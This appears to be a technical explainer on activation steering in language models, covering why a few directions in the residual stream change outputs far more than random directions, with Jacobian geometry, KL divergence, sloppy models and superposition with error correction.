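# Why a few activation directions change a language model's output far more than random directions

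## Activations, directions and interventions

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can pause this computation, add a vector to one of the lists and let the model continue. How much the output changes depends heavily on the vector's direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google DeepMind. Without intervention, the model continued the opening "The other day I met someone who" with a person thinking of moving to Austin, Texas. When the researchers rotated the numbers at an early layer 30 degrees towards a "poverty" direction, the model instead described someone "so poor that he had no money to buy food", who asked for bread and water. A change of the same size in a random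 direction usually has little effect on the output.

To test random pushes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared how far each push moved the model's internal state near the last layer, and did not compare text. At every angle, the wealth direction (poverty is its low end) moved that state further than random directions did on at least 63% of 30 test prompts. On the other prompts, the random push moved it as far or further, so the contrast is a tendency that shows clearly only over many prompts.

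### The residual stream

The usual picture of what happens inside such a model comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. Each layer then has two parts. Attention copies information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both parts read the current vector, compute something from it and add the result back in:

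$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{result}(x_{\text{before}})$$

The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a vector called an activation. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, activations of 3,584 numbers each, and a vocabulary of 256,128 entries (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*).

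Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever a researcher adds stays there unless a later layer writes its negative, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A random push at layer 2 therefore does not fade on its own, which makes its weak effect more puzzling. If the output hardly changes, the later layers either cancelled the push or added little in response to it, and the unembedding turned what was left into small changes in score.

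Elhage and colleagues also note that if you rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves identically. The 3,584 individual coordinates therefore have no special status in the architecture, and researchers have to look for any structure in the stream along directions that may mix all of them.

### Directions, features, steering and ablation

A direction is a vector $d$ of length one in this space. The component of an activation $x$ along $d$ is the dot product $d \cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ extends in that direction. There are infinitely many directions, but at most 3,584 can be mutually perpendicular in Gemma-2-9B.

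A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents and uses: that the text is French, say, or that the person in the story is a woman. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, which, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts it in summary, holds that linear directions in activation space represent high-level concepts. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

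$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $f_i$ are usually assumed to be zero for any given $x$, and there may be more features than dimensions (superposition, in which feature directions are only nearly perpendicular). This account is still a hypothesis. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a direction can steer text in an interpretable way without corresponding to any feature of the model.

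Steering means adding a chosen vector while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the push, and its sign sets which way along $d$ the activation goes. Ablation means removing whatever the activation already has along a direction:

$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\, d$$

Steering tests whether later layers respond when a component is added or increased, and the researcher chooses the size of the change. Ablation tests whether the computation depends on a component already present, so the activation determines the size of the change. If an activation has almost no component along a direction, ablating that direction does almost nothing, even if steering along it would have a large effect. The two interventions can also have different effects when the changes are the same size. Lee and Heimersheim cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic in which removing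 a feature affected the output much more than doubling it did, though both move the activation by the same distance.

### Where candidate directions come from

A contrastive direction comes from prompts that differ in one concept. For their gender direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", recorded the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the differences:

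$$d_{\text{contrast}} \propto \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(a(s_i^+) - a(s_i^-)\right)$$

Averaging over the sentence pairs tends to cancel accidental differences between the sentences but keeps the difference that every pair shares. The result was then scaled to length one.

The number of pairs varies between methods. Activation Addition, an early method, uses a single pair, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used between 204 and 900 pairs per behaviour. More pairs do not guarantee a good direction, since a concept may not shift activations the same way in every sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the differences for individual pairs point in a similar direction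 to their average.

The other common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on stored activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of weights, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses those weights to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training penalizes the SAE for rebuilding activations badly and for using many directions at once. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and a million learned directions, which they call latents.

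The word "latent" is meant to distinguish an SAE's directions from the features that the model itself uses. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a few latents at a time, and this objective doesn't measure whether later layers respond to a latent. A contrastive direction is the difference in activations between two sets of prompts, which may not be what the model acts on. Both kinds of direction are candidates, and moving activations along them is a way to test whether the model uses them.

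### How to measure the effect

Researchers measure the effect of a push by running the model on the same prompt with and without it, then comparing the two runs in three main places.

One place to measure the change is a late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the straight-line ($L^2$) distance between the activations with and without the push at the second-to-last layer. This distance picks up small changes and reflects the push's effect after many layers of processing. But it also counts differences that the unembedding would discard, and its scale varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

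Another is the prediction itself. If $p$ is the original probability distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution after the push, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the push shifts probability among tokens. For small pushes, it grows with the square of the push's length, a standard approximation that *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out. Ratios in KL are therefore larger than the corresponding ratios in length. If one direction produces 100 times the KL of another at the same small length, a push a tenth as long along the stronger direction produces the same KL as the original push along the weaker one.

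The last place to measure a push's effect is in the text, or in some score of behaviour. Raj gives the model two answers to a question, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that does not, and tracks how much probability moves to the first. This measure is the closest to what people usually want from steering, but it is also the narrowest. A push can raise KL a great deal by scrambling the prediction without changing the scored behaviour, so a direction that is strong by KL may not be strong for a particular behaviour.

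### Equal length

A long enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a comparison of directions means little unless the pushes have the same length. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation lengths vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the model, so the same vector can be large relative to the activations in one place and negligible in another. Raj therefore reports each push as a fraction of the typical activation length at its layer. Pushes can also be compared with the distance between real activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an older model with 768 dimensions, Lee and Heimersheim found that two activations are about 82 units apart on average, and they tested pushes from zero to 101 units.

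Adding a vector creates a further complication, because it usually changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. Gemma 2 rescales the input to every attention and feed-forward part to a standard size. If a push makes the activation longer, this rescaling shrinks everything else the activation carried. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid the problem with a norm-matched perturbation, which rotates the activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ and keeps its length fixed:

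$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \|a\|\, \frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. Dropping the parallel part ensures that no direction's measured effect comes from merely stretching or shrinking $a$. At 30 degrees, the angle in the poverty example, the activation keeps about 87% of its component along $a$ and moves by about 52% of its length. This change is large, but it is the same size for every direction.

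Luo and colleagues argue for matching vectors by how much they disrupt the output, because vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts. They adjust each vector until all of them cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, then compare their effects on the behaviour of interest. This suits their question of whether a steering vector affects its intended concept in particular. It would not suit this report, which aims to explain why vectors of equal length disrupt the output unequally.

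### What counts as a random direction

The simplest way to choose a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and scale the vector to the desired length. This sampling is isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely. Many steering experiments use it as a control, including those in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). But real activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others, and isotropic sampling does not account for this difference.

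A matched random direction keeps the statistics of real activations but leaves out the concept. Lee and Heimersheim build one version from the difference between two artificial activations drawn with the same covariance as real ones, and another from the difference between two real activations on unrelated texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 differences between randomly paired prompts, which follows the contrastive method but removes the shared concept. If a contrastive direction beats only the isotropic control, its effect might come from resembling any difference between activations. If it also beats this stricter control, the concept accounts for part of the effect.

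At least one finding has depended on the choice of control. Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic random step of the same length, which looked like a defect in SAEs. When Lee and Heimersheim used matched random steps instead, most of the difference disappeared, although the result varied by layer.

Matched controls can also mislead. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) pushed activations towards unrelated ones. Such a push contains the negative of the starting activation, so it partly erases that activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this erasure by itself raises the measured effect, and Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result. A control can also resemble the direction it is meant to test.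 Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each pair difference before averaging, which should destroy the concept. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real steering vector (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Judged only on its average effect, the steering vector passed their test against isotropic directions but failed it against the sign-flipped vectors.

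### The question

For a given model, activation, push length and measure of effect, each direction's sensitivity is the change that a push of that length along it produces. Measuring the effect in KL divergence, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most sensitive direction they tried was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Why do sensitivities differ so much when every push has the same length, and how many directions are among the most sensitive?

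"A few important directions" could mean three different things. One small subspace, of perhaps 50 dimensions out of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584, might matter for every prompt, while removing the rest would have little effect. Sensitivity might instead fall steeply from direction to direction with no clear cutoff, so that the number of special directions depends on the chosen threshold. Or the model might have tens of thousands of potent directions, more than it has dimensions, with only a handful involved in any given prompt. These possibilities can be hard to tell apart at a single activation, because each allows a few strong directions and many weak ones. Researchers can distinguish them by checking whether the same directions stay strong on other prompts.

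## Why a random direction mostly misses: the geometry

For a small change to an activation, the change in a language model's output is approximately a matrix times the change in the activation, as it is for any smooth function. This approximation is enough to explain how two changes of equal length can have very unequal effects, and why a random change almost never has one of the strongest effects.

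### The Jacobian

Take an activation $x$ at one layer and token position, and let $f(x)$ stand for something the model computes from it later, such as the activation near the last layer. After a small push $v$, the later quantity is

$$f(x + v) = f(x) + Jv + O(\|v\|^2)$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th later number changes as the $j$-th number of the activation changes. The last term collects the terms that shrink at least as fast as the square of the push's length. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) use the same expansion for image classifiers in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, and point out that for a small enough push the last term is negligible and $J$ determines the response. For such a push, the gain is $\|Jv\| / \|v\|$, the size of the later change divided by the size of the push.

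Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the Jacobian across several layers has a particular form:

$$J = (I + B_n) \cdots (I + B_2)(I + B_1)$$

The identity matrix $I$ copies the push forward unchanged, and $B_k$ is the response of layer $k$. If no later layer responds to a push, its gain is 1. The gain is above 1 if later layers add to the push and below 1 if they partly cancel it.

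The Jacobian $J$ describes how the layers respond to small changes around one activation. Its entries are different on another prompt, so a direction that had a large effect on the output may have little effect there.

### Gains along perpendicular axes

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits its action into separate channels:

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the push, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the response. $J$ takes the component of the push along each $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and places the result along $u_i$. So $\sigma_i$ is the gain of a push along $v_i$. The pushes of length one form a sphere, and $J$ turns this sphere into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths $\sigma_i$. If the singular values were all equal, the ellipsoid would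 also be a sphere, and every push direction would have the same gain.

Now take a random push $r$ of length one and write it in terms of these axes, $r = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The squares $a_i^2$ add up to 1. Since the $u_i$ are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared gain:

$$\|Jr\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, a_i^2$$

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, with the $a_i^2$ as weights. An isotropic random push favours no axis, so over many draws each of the $d$ weights has the same mean. They sum to 1, so that mean is $1/d$, and

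$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jr\|^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) derives the same result in matrix form. The push with the largest effect lies entirely along the axis with the largest singular value, and its squared gain is $\sigma_1^2$.

A random push therefore has the average squared gain, while the best push has the maximum. The difference is small with only two axes, of gains 10 and 0.1. The average of 100 and 0.01 is about 50, so a random push has a typical gain of about 7, compared with 10 for the best push. The difference becomes large when there are many dimensions and only a few strong axes.

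### From gain to KL divergence

So far we have measured the gain as distance in a later layer. The KL divergence grows with the square of a small push. It is at its minimum, zero, when there is no push, so its slope there is zero. As *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) notes, the linear term in its expansion therefore vanishes, which leaves the squared term as the first.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, work out that term for a push at the very end of the model, just before the unembedding. If the push changes the score of token $t$ by $\Delta_t$, and $p$ is the original prediction, then

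$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{t \sim p}(\Delta_t)$$

The variance weights each token by its original probability. A push that raises every score by the same amount has no effect because the softmax cancels it. A push that changes only the scores of very unlikely tokens has almost no effect. So pushes of equal length can produce very different KL divergences, even with no layers between them and the output.

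Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with probability 50%, and a push raises one score by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The variance of these changes is 0.04, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.02, close to the exact value of 0.0199. A push ten times as long changes each score by 2. The formula then gives a divergence of 2, a hundred times as much, which is about 50% higher than the exact value of 1.33.

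For a push at an earlier layer, the later layers act first and the unembedding second. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, combine the two steps:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top J^\top H J\, v$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian from the layer of the push to the final activation, and $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding's rows, weighted by each token's current probability. The matrix $J^\top H J$ also has perpendicular axes. For a push $v$ along one of them, the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \|v\|^2$, where $g$ is the axis's gain, measured by its effect on the prediction. At equal length, a push along an axis with ten times the gain therefore produces about a hundred times the divergence. The argument about averages still holds with $g$ in place of $\sigma$, but the axes may differ from those for $\sigma$ because the unembedding can discard a large change in the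 final activation.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B. Suppose also that, at some activation, 40 axes have a gain of 10 and the other 4,056 have a gain of 0.1. These gains are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The 40 special axes contribute $40 \times 100 = 4{,}000$ to the total squared gain, and the ordinary axes contribute $4{,}056 \times 0.01 \approx 41$. So 1% of the dimensions account for 99% of the squared gain. Dividing the total by 4,096 gives a mean squared gain of 0.99, so a random push has a typical gain of about 1, compared with 10 for a push along a special axis.

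A random push puts about 1% of its squared length on the special axes, so the part along those axes is about 10% as long as the whole push. A gain of 10 makes the response about 1. The push overlaps much less with any single fixed direction, such as one special axis or a steering vector. The squared overlap averages 1/4,096, so the typical overlap is 1/64.

| Push of length one | Share of squared length on the special axes | Gain | KL divergence relative to a random push |
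|---|---|---|---|
| Along a special axis | 100% | 10 | about 100 |
| Half on the special axes | 50% | 7.1 | about 50 |
| A tenth on the special axes | 10% | 3.2 | about 10 |
| Random | about 1% | about 1 | 1 |
| Along an ordinary axis | 0% | 0.1 | about 0.01 |

The KL column is calculated by treating the gains as effects on the prediction. The middle rows show that a direction can have a strong effect without matching any special axis. A direction with a tenth of its squared length along such axes already produces ten times the KL of a random push.

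The gain also varies little between random pushes, by only about 11% from draw to draw in this example, because the squares of 40 small components average out. To reach a gain of 2, a random push would need just over four times its usual share on the special axes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses a bound in its proofs that puts the chance of this below one in a hundred trillion. A researcher who tested thousands of random directions would find them all about equally weak, and might wrongly conclude that the model has no strong ones.

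A random push still has some effect. Its gain is ten times that of an ordinary axis, and nearly all of its effect comes from the 1% of its squared length that lies on the special axes. In the linear account, a random push ten times as long as a push along a special axis has the same effect.

*JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this hidden component to get more varied pictures from an image generator. It multiplies an isotropic random vector by $J^\top J$, which scales the component along each axis by that axis's squared gain. In the worked example, one such multiplication would raise the special axes' share of the squared length from 1% to more than 99.99%. Even a version that needs less computation, with a single multiplication by $J$, consistently outperformed isotropic random pushes.

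### Why the gains could become so unequal

Each attention head or neuron in a language model reads only part of the activation. An attention head multiplies the activation by three matrices to produce its queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, each matrix has 64 rows, so a head reads at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. Ignoring normalization, a push perpendicular to all of those rows leaves the head's calculation unchanged. A neuron in GPT-2's feed-forward network reads only one direction, because it takes a single dot product with the activation. Llama 3 uses gated neurons, which multiply two such readings together, as the equations in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) show.

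Training determines which directions these parts read. Each training step changes a neuron's reading weights by a multiple of the activation it received, and that multiple depends on how much a change in the neuron's output would have improved the prediction. The weights therefore build up along directions in which real activations vary in ways that help predict text, while other directions get little reinforcement. This makes unequal gains likely, but it isn't enough to predict how unequal they will be.

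Small differences between directions can compound over many layers. If each of 24 layers stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%, the final gains are about 9.8 and 0.08, close to those in the worked example. This requires every layer to stretch and shrink the same two directions. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how unequal the gains can be. That limit can grow in this way with every layer, but they caution that the actual inequality need not.

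A push that no later layer responds to reaches the end of the model at its original length, a gain of 1, so very weak directions need a further explanation. Later layers may cancel most of the push. The unembedding may also change every plausible token's score by nearly the same amount, which barely affects the prediction. And the final normalization divides by the size of the whole activation, so a push that kept its length has less effect when the layers have added much else.

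None of this forces a model to depend on one small subspace. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the 12 attention heads have 768 query rows in total, which equals the number of dimensions, and the 3,072 neurons read four times as many directions. Together they can cover the whole space. Wang and colleagues show that stacking normalization layers does not add directions with exactly zero effect, because the residual connection carries whatever each normalization removes past that layer. If a trained model has thousands of directions with almost no effect, the cause is its learned weights. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured a steep decline in sensitivity across directions, spanning more than six orders of magnitude in KL.

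Research on how networks train indirectly supports this view. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) discusses image classifiers of many designs, with between 0.6 and 50 million weights. During training, their predictions followed paths that 50 dimensions capture almost completely. Mao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the task and to the data, in which a few directions also carry most of the variation. Limited flexibility cannot explain it, since such networks can fit even random labels. The paper studies how predictions change during training, and its mathematics covers linear models, so the result applies to activation pushes only by analogy.

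Golden reports that language models from several families operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces", but this is only indirect evidence of how they respond to small pushes. He computes a matrix with the attention weights, the normalization and part of each gated neuron held fixed at their values for one input. The matrix reproduces the output at that input almost exactly. But a real push would change the fixed values too, so the matrix is not the ordinary Jacobian, and its singular values are not the gains of small pushes.

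### Earlier forms of the same idea

Scientists found this pattern in other models with many adjustable parameters before language models existed. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) describes models of cell biology that are over a thousand times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. The sensitive combinations are called "stiff" and the insensitive ones "sloppy". Sloppiness arises in a sum of decaying exponentials, for example, because one decay rate can fall without much effect on the total if others rise to compensate. But a model with several parameters isn't necessarily sloppy. In fitting a plane to data, all directions in parameter space matter about equally.

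*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015), a review of this work, reports that when parameter combinations are ranked by importance, each tends to matter less than the one before by a roughly fixed factor, with no clear boundary between stiff and sloppy combinations. "A few important directions" in a language model might similarly mean that importance falls steeply from one direction to the next without a cutoff.

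Transtrum and colleagues warn that measured sensitivities depend on the choice of units. For example, changing one rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the sensitivities without changing any prediction. Comparisons of activation pushes at equal length similarly depend on how length is measured. Measuring each push relative to the natural variation of activations along its direction could change the ranking, which is one reason to use matched random directions as well as isotropic ones.

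Engineers developed a version that looks for one subspace across all inputs. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, take a function with many inputs and a single output, and average the products of its derivatives over the input space:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top\right]$$

Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the mean squared slope of the function along the matching eigenvector. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the active subspace, a name that Constantine and colleagues take from a 2010 thesis by Russi. Their example is the two-input function $\exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$, which changes fastest along $(0.7, 0.3)$ and not at all along $(-0.3, 0.7)$, so its active subspace is one-dimensional. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) cautions that not every function has an active subspace, and recommends choosing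 the subspace's dimension at the largest gap between eigenvalues.

An average of this kind can hide directions that matter on only some inputs. Suppose the 40 special axes in the worked example pointed in new random directions on every prompt. The average of $J^\top J$ over many prompts would then have a gain of about 1 in every direction, even though each prompt had 40 strong axes. Averaging $J$ itself raises a related problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared averaged and individual Jacobians in four open language models, and they warn that the singular values of the average can differ grossly from those of the individual Jacobians.

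The closest precedent comes from image classifiers, which could be made to mislabel an image by tiny, carefully chosen changes but tolerated much larger random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard explained this gap in 2016. Near a flat boundary between two labels, only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings an image closer to the other label. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically overlaps with the perpendicular by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-chosen change to alter the label. For the large photographs in their tests, $\sqrt{d}$ was about 400.

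They also studied an intermediate case, in which an attacker may choose the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The change must then be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum length, which is only ten times the minimum when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. The factor of ten in the worked example arises for the same reason, since a fixed vector overlaps with a random subspace just as a random vector overlaps with a fixed subspace.

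Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four pairings of a classifier and an image set. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average length needed was within 10% of the prediction. Their proof requires the boundaries to be nearly flat, and the close agreement suggests that they were. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

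### What the linear account leaves out

The Jacobian describes the effect of small pushes, but steering often uses large ones. A 30-degree rotation moves an activation by about half its length, and the Jacobian at the starting point is not guaranteed to apply that far away.

Wang and colleagues derive a safe step length, below which the squared term for KL is reliable. It is proportional to the smallest squared gain among the directions considered. Along a weak direction the squared term is tiny, so even slight curvature in the model can outweigh it, and the approximation may fail there first. This affects random pushes because they lie mostly along weak directions whenever the strong ones are few. In a small synthetic model, Wang and colleagues found that their formula still gave almost exactly the right steering direction at steps typically 82 to 1,183 times the safe length. The formula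 can therefore identify the right direction even when the size of the effect is no longer guaranteed to match the approximation.

The linear account also has no thresholds. Doubling a push always doubles the later change, so the ratio between the effects of a special direction and a random one is the same at every length. Experiments with longer pushes have found plateaus, where the model barely responds up to some length and then changes sharply. This behavior does not fit the linear account. In the worked example, a random push has a component of about 1/64 along each of 4,096 axes, and in the linear account all of these components contribute to the later change, however small.

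## Thresholds and superposition: why diffuse noise is suppressed

A random push consists of tiny components along many features. If later layers removed every component below some threshold, the push would lose nearly all of its effect, while a push of the same length along a single feature would pass through in full. Theory suggests that language models do something like this, because they probably represent far more features than they have dimensions. This creates a constant background of small unwanted signals, and a network that computes with those features has to keep the background from growing.

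### Superposition and interference

In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, the overlap causes interference: a measurement of one feature also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present on the same input. Suppose the features in a set $S$ are present, each with strength 1. The dot product of the activation with the direction of feature $i$ is then

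$$d_i \cdot x = [\,i \in S\,] + \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} d_i \cdot d_j$$

The bracket is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum is the interference.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate that when $k$ features with random directions are present in $d$ dimensions, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 10 features in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.05, compared with 1 for a feature that is present. The total number of features does not appear in the formula because absent features contribute nothing. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at once.

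The total number of features matters for the worst case, since more features mean more chances of an unusually large reading. Suppose there are 100,000 features and one counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.3. With 10 features present, that threshold is six times the typical interference, so false readings almost never occur. With 50 present, the typical interference rises to 0.11, and about 330 absent features cross the threshold by chance. Li and colleagues prove that a layer of threshold units can detect every pair of features that occur together if its width is a modest multiple of $k \log m$, where $m is the total number of features and $k$, the number present, is much smaller. Doubling the number present therefore requires far more additional width than doubling the total.

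Separating signal from interference in this way takes a nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. The first feature can point in the positive direction and the second in the negative, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers $f_1$ from $x$ and $f_2$ from $-x$ whenever only one of them is present. This fails when both are present, which becomes rare as the features become sparse. Any linear readout, by contrast, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

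### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

Storing features is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that perform logical operations on features in superposition. The basic operation is AND, which a neuron can compute for two binary features as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With one neuron per pair, $m$ features would need about $m^2/2$ neurons. The paper gives a design that uses fewer neurons, in which each neuron reads a random subset of the features and activates if at least two of them are present. Averaging over all the neurons that read both features $i$ and $j$ gives a good estimate of whether both are present, because other features contribute rarely and their contributions mostly average out.

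But the estimate is slightly wrong, and the next layer has to compute with it. Hänni and colleagues point out that the error can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer doubled it, an interference of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, closer to "present" than to "absent". They solve this by placing an error-correction layer after each layer that computes.

The correction works because a binary feature has only two legitimate values. Between 0 and 1, Hänni and colleagues use the function

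$$\text{round}(x) = 3\left(\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{3}) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{2}{3})\right)$$

A reading of 0.2 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1, so rounding removes any error below a third and keeps the signal. The layer has too few neurons to round every feature separately, so it writes each feature as a pattern of +1s and −1s on a small random set of neurons and rounds the neurons. Rounding can fail at a neuron shared by three or more of the features present, or where the interference adds up to more than a third. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for up to roughly $d^{1.5}$ features, these failures stay limited enough for a network of width $d$ to compute with that many features through many layers. For Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, $d^{1.5}$ is about 215,000, but the theorem leaves out logarithmic factors, so this number only indicates the scale.

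With thresholds of this kind, a push along one feature can have an effect when a push of the same length spread over many features has none. Suppose a component must exceed 0.3 to have any effect. A push of length 1 along one feature clears the threshold. If the same push is spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular features, each receives $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, and none clears it. The evenly spread push would need a length of about 9.5 to have any effect, which is 32 times the 0.3 needed along a single feature. A random push can be shorter than an even one because its components vary. The largest of 1,000 is typically about 0.11, so a random push reaches its first threshold at a length of about 2.8, still nine times the length needed along a single feature.

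This also suggests why a model would suppress random pushes even though they never occur in training. Interference occurs on every ordinary input, so training rewards removing it. A random push, much like interference, produces small readings along many features, so the same mechanism would remove it.

Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be far from real networks. They assume that features are binary and sparse, and they say their whole view of the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". If features take continuous values, a reading of 0.2 may be a weak but real signal, and rounding would erase it. For practical use, they suggest a gentler filter that sets readings below a cutoff to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. They also cite the flat regions that Heimersheim and Mendel found around GPT-2's activations, but only as weak evidence of error correction.

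Small trained networks give mixed evidence on whether training produces computation in superposition. In one much-discussed task, a network with 50 neurons must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues argued that a network trained on the usual squared error mostly exploits a mixing term in the task instead of computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, reports a different outcome when training minimizes the fourth power of the error. This loss penalizes large errors much more heavily, which discourages handling half of the features well and neglecting the rest, and the network learned all 100 about equally well. Gradient descent can evidently find solutions that compute in superposition, but whether it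 does depends on the loss, and language models are trained on neither of these losses.

### A response model with an exponent

A hard threshold is an extreme case. To cover softer ones, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a push $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\!\left(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it, and $F$ converts the total into a response, which is assumed below to increase with the total. The exponent $p$ determines how much more effect a concentrated push has than a spread-out one. If a push of length 1 is split evenly between two perpendicular features with equal weights, each component is 0.71. At $p = 2$ the two terms add up to 1, the same as for a push along one feature. At $p = 3$ they add up to 0.71 and at $p = 4$ to 0.5, so the mixture has less effect than a push along one feature.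 As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest component counts and each feature has its own separate threshold.

At $p = 2$ the sum is a quadratic form, like the squared gain in the linear account:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i \cdot v)^2 = v^\top A\, v, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i\, f_i f_i^\top$$

$A$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, however many features go into it. If all $d$ eigenvalues are equal, every direction is equally sensitive. If they are unequal, some mixtures of the most sensitive features have more effect than the least sensitive feature alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a quadratic form therefore cannot make every feature more sensitive than the mixtures, and that this problem becomes severe when there are more features than dimensions.

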